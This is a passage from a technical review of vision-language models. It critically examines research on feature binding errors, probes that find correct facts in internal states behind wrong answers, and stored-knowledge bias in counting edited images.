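Cui and colleagues also traced where the index comes from. They could reliably change the answer by exchanging the visual tokens that covered the left and right squares along with the strips of background above and below them, but not by exchanging the squares' tokens alone. The image encoder had evidently spread information about position into the background tokens. When the researchers removed this information, accuracy fell but stayed above chance, because the language model could partly reconstruct the order in its middle layers. A VLM can therefore represent the layout of a scene even if pooling would lose left and right.

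### When the index is weak

Assouel and colleagues found that the model represented the target object's position less clearly, and made more binding errors, when the objects shared many features. To test whether the less clear representation caused the errors, they replaced the layer 18 vector at the last token position with an average from images that had more distinct objects and the same target position. The table gives the percentage of missing objects that the model described correctly.

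| Grid | Distinct objects | Objects that share features | The same, with the index replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 99 | 89 | 94 |
| 4 × 4 | 79 | 59 | 70 |

The replacement closed about half of the gap. Assouel and colleagues had to know the target's position to choose the replacement, so they did part of the model's task themselves. The experiment shows that the model can often retrieve the right properties once it has a clear index. It does not explain the other half of the gap, and Assouel and colleagues do not know why shared features weaken the index.

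Strengthening the index also helps with ordinary photographs. Cui and colleagues asked two small VLMs whether one object was left of, right of, above or below another, and amplified the position signal in the visual tokens. This corrected 40% of Gemma-3-4B's errors and 54% of Qwen2-VL-2B's, while random directions corrected 10% and 13%. They chose the strength separately for each image, which probably inflates the results, but they report that the gains persisted when they chose the strength on one set of images and tested it on another.

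### Crowds of similar objects

A row of cars in different colours is a harder test for binding, since the kind of object no longer helps to tell them apart. Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *InstaBind-Lite*, collected 524 photographs with groups of three to six objects of the same kind, mostly cars, bottles, people and the like. They labelled each object's colour (for people, the colour of their upper clothing) and its place in the row. The 9,580 questions have four levels:

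- from position to colour: "What color is the leftmost car?"
- from colour to position: "Where is the red car?"
- through a neighbour: "What color is the car to the right of the red car?"
- yes or no: "Is the middle car red?"

Xu and colleagues count a wrong answer as misbinding only if it matches another object in the group. In a row of red, white and blue cars, calling the red one "white" counts, but calling it "green" doesn't, because none of the cars is green. The table gives percentages of all answers, except in the last column, which gives the share of misbindings that matched an adjacent object.

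| Model | Correct | Matches another object | Matches no object | From an adjacent object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 54 | 34 | 8 | 79 |
| MiniCPM-V-2.6 | 71 | 19 | 7 | 81 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 72 | 19 | 7 | 77 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 76 | 14 | 7 | 83 |
| InternVL3-8B | 77 | 14 | 7 | 85 |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 80 | 6 | 10 | 78 |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 82 | 9 | 8 | 85 |

Misbinding averaged 19.8% for the five open models and 7.6% for the two commercial ones. Six of the seven models made this error more often than they named something outside the group.

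Xu and colleagues see the high share of adjacent sources as evidence that neighbours compete. The effect is probably real but smaller than it looks, because random picks would often be adjacent too. In a row of n objects, a wrong object picked at random has an average probability of 2/n of being adjacent to the target. That is 67% for three objects, and 391 of the 529 groups have only three. Across all the objects in the collection, random picks would be adjacent about 60% of the time, while Xu and colleagues observed roughly 81%.

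Some of the misbindings may also be ordinary colour errors. If a model misreads a dark blue car as black and another car happens to be black, the answer counts as misbinding. Xu and colleagues cropped the photographs to the target plus a narrow margin and asked for its colour. Misbinding fell from 34% to 15% for LLaVA-1.5, which suggests that the other objects had caused many of its errors. But it rose from 7% to 9% for Gemini-3.5-Flash and from 9% to 10% for Qwen3-VL-Plus. A crop can include fragments of a neighbour, but neighbours that are mostly out of view seem unlikely to cause as many swaps as fully visible ones. Many of these two models' apparent swaps are therefore probably colour errors that happened to match another object.

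### One object at a time

If objects interfere because the model processes them together, processing them one by one should help. In *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*, Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues (2026) first checked whether VLMs use a compositional code. They showed Qwen2.5-VL-7B single letters in four colours and compared the vectors for all 16 combinations of letter and colour. In a compositional code, a red L should be more similar to a red T than to a blue T, whereas in a conjunctive code it should be equally dissimilar to both. The similarities correlated at 0.93 with the compositional pattern and 0.63 with the conjunctive one.

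A perfectly compositional code would also have a correlation of 0.63 with the conjunctive pattern if one shared feature counts as a similarity of 0.5, because every combination is identical to itself in both ideal patterns. The 0.63 is therefore not evidence of a partly conjunctive code. When Haputhanthri and colleagues had the model search for a target among 49 other objects, it attended more to those that shared the target's colour or shape than to those that shared neither, as the interference account predicts.

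They then trained one copy of the model to answer directly and another to "point", which meant writing down the coordinates, shape and colour of each object in turn before answering. Both were almost perfect when the test images contained a single target, as the training images had. When the test images contained more targets, only the pointing model stayed accurate. Extra targets should make the search easier, so the direct model had probably learned some regularity of the training images instead of how to search.

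The difference was even larger for counting. After training on images with 6 to 10 objects, the direct model's accuracy dropped to 0% for larger counts, while the pointing model generalised well to images with 11 to 15. The 0% may exaggerate how badly the direct model saw the objects, since it never had to write a number above ten in training. The pointing model also kept a running tally by numbering its points, but this doesn't fully explain its success. A version that kept the numbers, shapes and colours but replaced the coordinates with dots did worse, as did one that wrote each description before its coordinates. These results fit the account of position as an index, in which the model first writes an object's coordinates and then uses that position to retrieve its colour and shape.

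Pointing also changes what happens inside the model. In Molmo-7B, an open VLM trained to point, attention moved from one object to the next as the model wrote their coordinates. When Haputhanthri and colleagues replaced the attention pattern for one object with that for a later one, the model continued from the later object and skipped those in between. In Qwen2.5-VL, accuracy fell substantially when a few of the heads responsible for these shifts were blocked from attending to the image, but not when random heads were blocked.

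The benefits are less certain outside simple drawings. On photographs, the pointing model generalised better to larger counts, but both models did poorly even on the counts they had been trained on. Xu and colleagues tried a version without training, prompting the models to list the objects from left to right with their colours before answering. Misbinding fell from 14% to 10% in InternVL3 and from 19% to 16% in MiniCPM-V, but LLaVA-1.5's accuracy dropped from 54% to 32%.

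### Errors that binding does not explain

If a binding failure causes an error, the wrong property should belong to something else in view, and the error should disappear when the object is alone. Many errors don't fit this pattern. In the experiment by Lewis and colleagues, CLIP named the wrong colour for about 6% of objects that were alone in the image. The VLMs tested in CIVET did little better than chance at telling whether a lone object was matte or glossy, and one of them hardly ever recognised cyan. When a model reports four legs for a picture of a single five-legged dog, the number can't have come from another dog in the picture.

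*What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?* (2026) classifies false descriptions by which step of binding fails, except for reports of objects that are not in the image, which can occur without a binding failure. But a binding failure can also cause such a report, as the false yellow X shows. To tell the two cases apart, one has to check whether all the features of the reported object appear somewhere in the image.

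Xu and colleagues' crops, which show the target nearly alone, give a rough idea of how many colour errors in photographs could come from binding failures. All seven models named the target's colour correctly between 67% and 72% of the time on the crops, compared with 48% to 74% on the full photographs. Such different models are unlikely to be equally good at seeing colours, so ambiguous colours or the scoring may have limited them all. Cropping reduced LLaVA-1.5's error rate from 52% to 32%, and some of that gain may come from no longer having to find the right object. Qwen3-VL-Plus did slightly worse on the crops (72%) than on the full photographs (74%), so there is no sign that interference from neighbouring objects caused most of its errors.

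## Whether the right fact is present when the answer is wrong

If a VLM names the wrong colour for the only object in an image, that colour can't have come from another object. The right colour may still be present in the model's internal states. To find out, an experimenter has to look for it in those states when the model processes the images it got wrong.

*Vision language models are blind* (2024) reported that leading VLMs of the time often failed simple questions about shapes, such as whether two circles overlap. Despite the title, these failures alone do not show that the models lacked information about the overlap.

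### Comparing the encoder with the answer

Chandhok and colleagues compared a VLM's written answers with linear probes on the outputs of the image encoder, the projector and the language model. The table gives the percentage correct for LLaVA-1.5-7B.

| Question | Guessing | Encoder probe | Projector probe | Language model probe | Written answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of object | 7 | 97 | 96 | 91 | 90 |
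| Dog breed | 7 | 92 | 89 | 26 | 20 |
| Bird species | 7 | 92 | 87 | 34 | 35 |
| Number of objects, one to four | 25 | 93 | 94 | 81 | 81 |
| Above, below, left or right | 25 | 50 | 51 | 61 | 63 |

These averages over all images set a minimum on how often the probe was right when the answer was wrong. For dog breeds, the encoder probe was right on 92% of the images and the written answer on 20%. Even if the probe was right on every image the model got right, it was also right on another 72% of the images, which is 90% of those the model got wrong. For counting, the same calculation gives at least 63%. The calculation assumes that the probe and the model were tested on the same images, and it gives no minimum for the last row, where the answers were more accurate than the probe.

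The encoder probe had an advantage because it was trained on labelled photographs of the breeds in the test. But the probe on the language model's output had the same training and reached only 26%, so the labels cannot explain the whole gap. Breed information must have become much harder to read inside the language model, at least from the average over all tokens that this probe received.

Chandhok and colleagues attribute errors about spatial relations to the encoder, but their own figures are hard to reconcile with that. The 13-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5 answered 74% of these questions correctly, while a probe of the encoder's averaged image features reached only about 50% and a language model without the images got 26%. The extra correct answers must have come from the image features, so the features held more information than the probe could find in their average. Takishita,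 Gala and colleagues, in *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, argue from experiments on three CLIP-based VLMs that the language model can make up for weak visual features. It can do so only if the features contain something from which it can work out the relation.

Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden in plain sight*, also conclude that the bottleneck is the language model's ability to interpret visual representations. They tested VLMs on six tasks that depend heavily on vision, such as deciding which of four marked points corresponds to a reference point. The VLMs often scored at chance, even though their image encoders had the information needed. The VLMs' choices also resembled those of models that received no image. When the researchers probed the visual representations at every layer of the VLM, accuracy stayed close to that of the encoder alone.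 Learned additions to the prompt improved the VLMs' answers only somewhat.

This result may be compatible with the sharp drop for dog breeds, because Fu and colleagues probed the visual representations, while Chandhok and colleagues averaged the whole output of the language model. Both results would follow if the information stayed at the visual tokens and little of it reached the positions where the model forms its answer.

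### Looking for "red" behind the answer "green"

Veikherman and colleagues examined errors one at a time. Their probe, VELens, uses the logit lens to rank the vocabulary at each visual token, then measures how high the true colour ranks compared with the other colours.

Suppose that red and green were the only colours. The method looks at four spellings of each word (with or without a capital letter, and with or without a leading space). At one visual token on the lamp, in one layer, the best-placed spelling of "red" might rank 40th in the vocabulary, while the spellings of "green" rank 25th, 90th, 300th and 2,000th. Three of the four are below "red", so the token's score is 3/4. Averaging over all the visual tokens in the object's box gives a score S₁ for the first layer, and repeating this for every layer gives S₂, S₃ and so on. A logistic regression turns the scores into a probability,

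p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b + w₁S₁ + w₂S₂ + …))),

where b and the weights w₁, w₂, … come from training. If p is high enough, the probe counts "red" as present. For training, Veikherman and colleagues used objects that people had labelled as red and objects that people had labelled as not red.

"Red" can therefore count as present even when it ranks far from the top. This helps because, for a visual token on a lamp, words such as "light" or "pole" may rank above any colour. Using the colour word's probability instead of its rank did much worse.

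A second check concerns the object, and its most accurate version measures how strongly the words "traffic light" in the question attend to patches inside the light's box compared with patches outside it. Veikherman and colleagues count the evidence as present only if both checks succeed.

LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered questions about the colour, material or shape of one object in each of 6,074 photographs from Visual Attributes in the Wild. Every question listed the permitted answers (11 colours, 15 materials or 5 shapes) in random order. LLaVA was wrong 39.2% of the time.

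The probe's quality is measured by its AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen true property scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5. With both checks combined, the AUC was 0.95 for LLaVA and 0.91 for Qwen. Shape was the hardest property, probably because a patch in the middle of a table can show that the table is red or wooden but not that it is round.

The probe also beat the alternatives on colours, materials and shapes that were missing from its training data. This suggests that it had not just memorised what red things look like, for example, since that would not help it with a new colour. It has only one input per layer, so it has far less capacity to learn the task itself than a probe that receives the full vectors.

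### From detections to a share of errors

The probe detected evidence for the right answer in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's. These percentages estimate the share of errors that are utilisation failures, but the probe can produce false positives and false negatives.

Veikherman and colleagues therefore derive limits on the true share. They alter each image in two ways that should leave the right answer unchanged, one adding noise to the object and the other blurring its surroundings. Four quantities matter, all of them shares of the errors that the model made on the original images:

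- U, the unknown share for which the internal states contain enough evidence for the right answer
- D, the share for which the probe finds that evidence in the original image
- D₋, the share for which it finds the evidence after the object becomes noisy
- D₊, the share for which it finds the evidence after the surroundings become blurred

The theorem states that

1 − (1 − D) / (1 − D₋) ≤ U ≤ D / D₊.

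The lower limit follows from a short argument. Let f be the probe's false-alarm rate, i.e., how often it reports evidence for errors where there is none. The errors for which it reports nothing must include those where the evidence is missing and the probe is correct about that, so

1 − D ≥ (1 − U)(1 − f), and hence U ≥ 1 − (1 − D) / (1 − f).

Nobody can measure f directly, because it is unknown which errors lack the evidence. The "probe-dominance" assumption is that f is no larger than D₋, meaning that the probe reports evidence no more often when the evidence is truly missing than it does across all errors after the noise. The upper limit needs a matching assumption, that the probe reports evidence at least as often when the evidence is truly there as it does across all errors after the blurring.

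For LLaVA, the published lower limit is 77.5%. Combined with D = 84.4%, this gives a calculated D₋ of about 31%, since 1 − 0.156/0.693 ≈ 0.775. The paper also gives 86.5% for LLaVA's detection rate on unaltered images without explaining the difference, and using that figure would make D₋ about 40%. For Qwen, the published lower limit of 61.0% implies a D₋ of about 23%. The upper limit is less informative. Blurring the surroundings raised LLaVA's detection rate only to 88.8%, which puts the limit at about 95%.

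The assumption may be generous, because Veikherman and colleagues chose a noise level at which the object was still identifiable. Some of the detections after the noise were therefore probably correct, and the true false-alarm rate could be well below D₋. On development data, the property probe for LLaVA was right 81% to 91% of the time, depending on the property. But that accuracy is for all images, and the probe may be less reliable on those that the model gets wrong.

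Utilisation failures make up at least half of LLaVA's errors unless the probe's false-alarm rate exceeds 69%, the value obtained by setting U = 50% in the inequality. For Qwen, the threshold is 40%, so the claim that most errors are utilisation failures is much safer for LLaVA than for Qwen.

### What could inflate the estimate

Some false alarms may come from stored knowledge. The visual tokens on a fire engine might rank "red" highly because the model associates fire engines with red, even if they hold little information about the paint. Noise hides the colour but also makes the fire engine harder to recognise, so it would suppress these false alarms and make D₋ too low. A better test would be to repaint the fire engine green and check whether the probe's reading changes.

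The score also compares the true colour with all the alternatives together. With 11 colours, there are 40 competing spellings, four for each of the other ten. If every spelling of "green" ranks above "red" but the other nine colours rank below it, "red" still scores 36/40 = 0.9. Depending on what the regression has learned, the probe could detect evidence for "red" at a lamp whose visual tokens favour "green". The model would then have used the colour its visual tokens favoured, so calling the error a utilisation failure would be misleading.

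Some answers that look like a failure to use a fact may only be disagreements about labels. To get a short list of answers, Veikherman and colleagues merged many labels. "Off white" became grey, "beige" became white, and "octagonal" became triangular. A model that calls an octagonal sign "round" is then marked wrong, although the expected answer, "triangular", is hardly better. The probe trains on the merged labels and can adapt to them, while the VLM has no chance to learn them.

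The probe also has an advantage because people drew the boxes that determine which visual tokens it reads, while the VLM has to find the object by itself. The attention check partly addresses this objection, since the words for the object did attend to the right region. However, Veikherman and colleagues removed images with several objects of the same kind but different properties, so their results don't cover scenes such as rows of differently coloured cars, where models often confuse one car with another.

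Even when the evidence is in the right visual tokens, it may become readable too late for the model to use. In Qwen, evidence for colours became much clearer near the last layers. At each layer, the question's tokens can take information from the visual tokens only as earlier layers left them, so the last layer's output at the visual tokens is never used. A probe that uses all the layers can therefore benefit from a form of the colour that the model has little or no opportunity to use. The colour must have been present in some form earlier, but the language model may have been unable to interpret it.

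These objections are a reason not to treat 77.5% as a firm minimum, though they don't suggest that the true share is small. The estimate also applies only to colour, material and shape in two 7-billion-parameter models.

### Raising attention to the object

If the evidence is present but unused, making the model attend more to the right visual tokens should correct some errors. Veikherman and colleagues tested this by adding 2 to the attention scores of the visual tokens in the object's box, for every text token and in every layer. This multiplies the weight of those visual tokens by e² ≈ 7.4 relative to all other tokens. They chose this strength because it turned fewer than 5% of right answers into wrong ones.

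The intervention corrected 25.2% of the errors where the probe had found evidence and 12% of those where it had not. In one example, the answer changed from "wood" to "glass".

The difference supports the diagnosis, and the corrected answers provide further evidence that does not depend on the probe. The intervention changed how much the text positions took from the visual tokens but left the visual tokens unchanged. Unless a corrected answer was right by luck, the information behind it must already have been in the visual tokens.

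It covers only a minority of the errors, though. Some corrections must be lucky, especially for shapes, which have only five possible answers. If luck explains all of the 12%, and was equally common among the errors where the probe had found evidence, the intervention revealed usable evidence in about 13% of those errors. If luck explains little of the 12%, the probe must have missed evidence in some of the remaining errors.

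About three quarters of the errors with detected evidence remained wrong. The probe may have been mistaken about many of them, or the labels may have been wrong. The colour may also have been present in a form that the language model could not use, in which case attending to it more would not help. Attention controls how much information moves between positions, but a later layer still has to turn that information into the word "red". Patching in the visual tokens from an image where the object has a different colour would help to separate these possibilities.

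### Attending to the right place

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing but Not Believing*, reached a similar conclusion from attention alone. They used images in which people had marked the evidence for the answer. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the early layers attended mainly to the text, while many later layers attended mainly to small regions that matched the marked evidence. In several families of VLMs, the later layers attended much more to the evidence than to the rest of the image, even when the answer was wrong.

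Attention to an object is weaker evidence than decoding the fact. An attention step computes Σ aⱼVxⱼ, where xⱼ is the vector at position j, V is a fixed matrix and aⱼ is the attention weight. The weight only scales the content that xⱼ supplies. A model could give a lamp the same weight whether it is red or green, or attend to a number plate whose digits the encoder never resolved.

Veikherman and colleagues used attention as a baseline both for locating objects and for identifying their properties. Attention from the object's name distinguished the object's region from the rest of the image with an AUC of 0.96 to 1.00. Attention from the names of colours, materials and shapes was much worse at identifying the right property, with AUCs of 0.67 to 0.83. Attention can therefore be good evidence that a model has located the traffic light but little evidence of whether it has information about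 the colour.

Liu and colleagues also used attention to improve answers. They selected the 10% of layers whose attention best matched the marked evidence, darkened the parts of the image those layers attended to least, and ran the model again. Across eight VLMs and four tests, most of which involved reading text in documents or photographs, the share of exactly correct answers rose by 5.67 percentage points on average. LLaVA-NeXT-7B improved the most, from 38.5% to 49.6%.

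These gains show that the models could have used the image better, but not that they had represented the right fact and failed to use it. Darkening the background changes what the image encoder receives, so the encoder may have represented the text better the second time. For technical reasons, Liu and colleagues also took the attention maps for the LLaVA-NeXT and InternVL3.5 models from Qwen2.5-VL. The largest gain, LLaVA-NeXT's, relied on a region that a different model had picked out, so it doesn't show that LLaVA-NeXT had located the evidence itself.

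### Counts that a probe can read

Counting extends the question to cases where the evidence is spread over several objects. El-Shangiti, Nurgazy and colleagues (2026), in *The Count Is There, but Misaligned*, generated images of one to nine coloured shapes on a white background and gave them to two InternVL2 and two Qwen3-VL models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They recorded the vector at the last prompt position in every layer, and trained one probe to predict the true count and another to predict the model's answer.

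Most kinds of probe recovered the true count with an F1 score above 80%, but InternVL2-1B answered correctly only 24% to 30% of the time. If we roughly treat the F1 score as an accuracy, a probe that was right on 80% of the images must have been right on at least 71% of the images that a model with 30% accuracy got wrong. The true count also became readable in earlier layers than the model's answer did.

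All the shapes had a fixed size, so images with more shapes also had more coloured pixels. A probe could have estimated the count from the coloured area even if the model had not separated the objects. Information about area could still have improved the answer, but it would not be a representation of number. El-Shangiti and colleagues repeated their analysis on photographs from the CountBench collection, where area is a less reliable cue.

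El-Shangiti and colleagues use "misaligned" in their title to describe the directions that the two probes read. They compared these sets of directions with a score that is 1 if the sets span the same space and 0 if they are at right angles. The score was close to 0 for the non-linear probes. They infer that the model holds the true count in one set of directions and forms its answer from another.

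The inference is doubtful, because two probes can read the same information along different directions when a vector holds it in several places. Results from Qwen3-VL-8B could help test this. The model was right more than 90% of the time on two of the four sets of images, so its answers there were almost the same labels as the true counts. If its two probes were also nearly at right angles on those sets, the low score would reflect how probes learn more than why models miscount. Training two probes on the same labels from different starting points would provide the missing baseline.

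El-Shangiti and colleagues also tried steering, but only in InternVL2-1B. For example, when the model answered "six" for an image of seven objects, they added the difference between the probe's directions for seven and six. On the images with varied colours and shapes, accuracy rose from about 27% to a peak of about 46%, while random directions did not help. This shows that the direction can affect the answer, but not that the model had the right count, because the experimenters used the true count to choose the direction. Steering towards the count that the probe reads from the model's own states would be a fairer test of whether the model had it.

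In their last experiment, a detector trained on the model's internal states flagged likely errors, and the experimenters told the model that its answer was definitely wrong and asked again, without supplying the correct answer. Accuracy rose by 5.3 percentage points on average and by up to 15.6. But a model told that its first answer was wrong can improve by guessing. With eight other counts to choose from, a random guess would be right 12.5% of the time. InternVL2-1B corrected only 8% to 17% of the errors that the detector had correctly flagged on the generated images. Qwen3-VL-8B corrected 25% to 61%, which is much better evidence that it could recover the count, although it had made only 18 errors on one set.

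Newer and stronger models also miscount objects that they can count with some help. In *DecoyCount*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) collected 1,586 real images containing decoys that can lead to a wrong count. Frontier models were right less than half of the time when asked a neutral question, but a cue about how to count raised their accuracy by 12.1 to 22.1 percentage points. In most VLMs whose design is public, the visual tokens do not depend on the question. If that is also true of these models, the visual tokens already contained the information behind the additional correct answers when the models miscounted, except where the cue made the answer easier to guess.

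## What stored knowledge about an object does to the description

Dogs usually have four legs, so a VLM asked to count a dog's legs can answer from stored knowledge, but there is no usual number of bottles on a shelf. Stored knowledge can spoil a description in two opposite ways. The model may give the answer that is true of most dogs without checking the dog in the image, or it may recognise an object but fail to report the facts it has stored about that kind of object.

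### One leg too many

*Vision Language Models Are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) studied the first fault with counterfactual images, which are edited so that the usual answer is wrong. For the test, called VLMBias, the researchers used an image generator to add a third leg to 23 birds and a fifth leg to 68 mammals, and they made similar small changes to logos, national flags, chess positions and game boards. People checked the images and rejected unclear ones. The questions, such as "How many legs does this animal have?", did not suggest the usual number.

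One part of the test involves no stored knowledge. It uses a grid in which the number of dots or tally marks per cell follows a regular pattern, except in one cell, and the model has to say how many that cell contains. The "usual" answer here is the number that would fit the pattern.

The table gives averages, in percent, for five leading models from 2025 or shortly before: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. The last column is the share of usual answers divided by the share of wrong answers.

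| Subject | Edit | Correct | Usual answer | Usual answer, as a share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | one leg added | 2 | 94 | 96 |
| Logos | a stripe, curve or similar feature changed | 6 | 93 | 99 |
| Flags | one star or stripe added or removed | 9 | 89 | 98 |
| Chess pieces | one piece removed or replaced | 26 | 68 | 92 |
| Game boards | one row or column added or removed | 2 | 93 | 96 |
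| Patterned grids | one cell breaks the pattern | 22 | 43 | 56 |

All five models named every subject and gave every count correctly on unedited images. On the edited images of animals, they were right only 2.12% of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 3.7 were never right.

That perfect score shows that the models know the subjects, but not that they can count the parts. A model that recognises a Go board can answer "19" without counting the lines. If it sees a board with 20 lines and cannot count that many, 19 is a sensible guess. The figures for game boards are therefore weak evidence that stored knowledge displaced a count. The figures for legs are better evidence, because there are never more than five to count.

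Vo and colleagues created the grids from scratch, so no model could have learned them, yet more than half of the wrong answers matched the surrounding pattern. The image itself must therefore also bias models towards the answer that fits the pattern.

When Vo and colleagues removed the backgrounds, average accuracy on the whole test rose from 17% to 38%, and the share of usual answers fell from 76% to 35%. This suggests that the backgrounds had helped trigger the usual answer. But usual answers fell by 41 percentage points and correct answers rose by only 21, so the models also made more errors of other kinds. They evidently had trouble counting even when they did not give the usual number.

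Of the 78 people in the study, those who saw each image for 2 seconds counted the altered animals' legs correctly 94% of the time. Those who saw it for 0.2 seconds were right 50% of the time and gave the usual number much more often. People also fall back on stored knowledge when they have little time to look, but the models had no time limit. Vo and colleagues later tested GPT-5, which raised the average on the whole test to 31% and counted 85% of the chess pieces correctly, but was right about the legs only 5% of the time.

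### Larger edits and newer models

*CounterCount* tests 16 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 from 2026, on 554 pairs of images. Each pair shows the same subject before and after an edit that changes how many of one part it has, such as a rabbit with four ears or a car with six wheels. Many of the edits are larger than a single extra leg. The models chose each answer from four numbers, and their average accuracy fell from 91.6% on the ordinary images to 49.5% on the edited ones. People scored 98.9% on the ordinary images and 97.5% on the edited ones.

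The human figures may overstate how accurate a single person would be, because each is based on the majority answer of 25 people per image. If each person were right 80% of the time, independently of the others, the majority would be right more than 99% of the time. The figures still show that the images are clear enough for people, and the individual scores on the altered animals in VLMBias also support this.

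The models got 49.5% of the counterfactual images right here, compared with 2% on the animals in VLMBias. Giving them four numbers to choose from explains little of this difference, because they still got 46.8% right when they had to complete a sentence without options. The larger edits, the wider range of subjects and the newer models are more likely explanations.

On counterfactual images, 77% of the errors gave the object's usual number of parts, compared with the 33% expected from picking at random among the three wrong options. *CounterCount* argues that poor counting would have spread the errors over different numbers. This does not quite follow, since a model that recognises a spider but cannot count its legs may well guess eight. In fact, accuracy on counterfactual images fell from 69% with two parts to count to 20% with seven or more. It did not fall this way on ordinary images,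 where stored knowledge gives the right answer however many parts there are.

Removing a part misled the models more often than adding one. They gave the usual number for 64% to 67% of images with a part removed, compared with 22% to 36% of images with a part added. The paper suggests that absent parts are easier to overlook. Another reason may be that legs and wheels are often out of view in ordinary photographs, so a model that sees three legs on a horse would usually be right to assume a fourth. A visible fifth leg can't be explained that way.

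The subject's appearance seems to be enough to trigger the usual answer. Replacing "parrot" with "animal" in the question made almost no difference to accuracy. Blurring everything except the parts to be counted raised accuracy on counterfactual images by 4.3 points on average and lowered the share of usual answers by 4.8 points. The gain is small, but the blur did not fully prevent recognition, because a leg or a wing can reveal what kind of animal it belongs to.

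### How far information about the edit gets

Vo and colleagues tested whether models give the usual number of legs because the image encoder misses the extra one. They trained linear probes on a small version of LLaVA-OneVision to distinguish four-legged from five-legged mammals. The probes were 95% accurate on the output of the image encoder, 91% after the projector and 89% on the last layer of the language model, but the model itself answered "four" for 99.4% of the five-legged animals. Vo and colleagues conclude that the language model overrides what the encoder detected.

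A probe could also have succeeded by detecting traces of editing, since a generator had added the fifth leg to existing images. Vo and colleagues partly addressed this by repeating the test with plain images of four or five rectangles, which a program can draw without editing. The probe on the encoder was 99% accurate, but the model answered correctly only 66% of the time.

This control weakens their conclusion, because the gap between the probe and the answer was 46 points for legs and still 34 points for rectangles, although there is no usual number of rectangles. Most of the gap for legs could therefore have arisen without any stored knowledge about animals. The language model in this VLM has 0.5 billion parameters, and larger models may behave differently.

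Zhou and colleagues measured how often the true count is readable in the middle layers of larger models before the usual number replaces it. For every layer, they trained a probe, a small network that reads a count from one to nine at the last position of the prompt. They trained the probes on photographs in which the VLM had counted the objects correctly. They then applied the probes to VLMBias images and looked at the cases where the model gave the usual number.

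A probe on at least one intermediate layer gave the true count a probability above 50% in 49.8% of these cases for Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 62.5% for the 7B version. Zhou and colleagues counted only layers where the probe was more than 90% accurate on other photographs.

These figures suggest that the true count was often available, but they leave about half of the 3B model's errors unexplained. The true count could also pass the threshold at any of several suitable layers, so judging the figures requires knowing how often a number that is neither true nor usual passes the same test. The later takeover by the usual number is less informative than it looks, because these cases were all selected for ending in that number, and a probe on a late layer is almost bound to pick up the answer the model is about to give.

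### From correlation to intervention

To test whether the information affects the answer, Zhou and colleagues asked the same question about both images in each of 197 pairs, one ordinary and one edited. Qwen2.5-VL-3B answered correctly for 138 of the ordinary images but only 6 of the edited ones. In 131 of those 138 cases, it gave the same answer after the edit.

They measured what each edit changed inside the model and at the output. Let t be the model's log odds of the true count of the edited image against the usual count, and let s be the same quantity according to the probe at one layer. For each pair,

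M = t(edited) − t(ordinary)

u = s(edited) − s(ordinary).

If the model uses what the probe reads, pairs with a larger u should also have a larger M. In layers 12 to 23 of the 3B model, which has 36 layers numbered from 0, M was only 0.12 higher for each standard deviation increase in u. In layers 24 to 35, it was 0.88 higher. The 7B version and LLaVA-1.6-7B also showed a strong relationship only in later layers, though it began at a different depth in each model.

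This part of the analysis is correlational. The strong relationship in the final layers was almost bound to appear, since the last layer's vector determines the answer. The weak relationship in earlier layers is more interesting, but it may be partly due to noisier probes, since probe accuracy rose sharply only after layer 16.

Zhou and colleagues ran the causal test only on the 3B model, using activation patching. In the run on the ordinary image, they replaced the vector at the last position with the one from the edited image. The table shows the average distance this moved t towards the edited count.

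| Where the replacement happens | Change in t |
|---|---|
| Before layer 27 | 0.067 |
| After the attention step of layer 27 | 0.227 |
| After the whole of layer 27 | 0.223 |
| After the last layer | 0.301 |

The attention step of layer 27 accounts for about half of the total effect, while the attention steps in the layers just before and after it add less than 0.01 each. In this model, layer 27 therefore seems to bring information about the edit to the place where the answer forms.

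The jump moves the answer towards the edited count, so it does not show where stored knowledge overrides the evidence. The earlier layers may also have held useful information at the last position, because after an early replacement the remaining layers still attend to the visual tokens of the ordinary image and can overwrite the replacement.

The total is also very small. Replacing the vector after the last layer is equivalent to replacing the answer, so 0.301 must be the whole average effect of the edit. An effect of this size multiplies the odds of the true count by e^0.301, or about 1.35. If the model's odds for "two legs" over "three legs" were 1,000 to 1 for an ordinary ostrich, the edit would reduce them only to about 740 to 1.

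This is hard to reconcile with the idea that strong visual evidence is outweighed by even stronger stored knowledge. Both images in a pair show the same kind of subject and come with the same question, so the prior's contribution to the log odds cancels in M, leaving only the evidence. A model that gave an extra leg its proper weight should have a large M, even if it still answered with the usual number. The average may hide a few pairs with large effects, but for most pairs the edit seems to have had little influence on the answer.

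Stored knowledge could still be responsible if recognising the ostrich keeps the model from using the visual tokens that cover its legs. Stored knowledge would then block the visual evidence rather than outweigh it. The attention measurements in *CounterCount* fit this account. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the position that predicts the answer attended 35% more to the edited part of counterfactual images when the answer was correct than when it was wrong. In Gemma-3-4B, the difference was 20%. But these comparisons are between different images, and some edits may attract more attention simply because they are easier to see.

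*CounterCount* also reports that doubling or tripling the weight of the edited part in selected attention heads, and in some settings hiding the rest of the image from those heads, raised accuracy by 3.3 points across 14 open models. Like the attention boost that Veikherman and colleagues tried for colours, this is causal evidence that the visual tokens contained useful information that the models had not used. But the gain is probably inflated, because it comes from the best of 12 settings for each model, and it is small next to the 42-point drop between ordinary and counterfactual images. Underused evidence at the edited part may explain more than 3.3 points of that drop, but this experiment does not show that it does.

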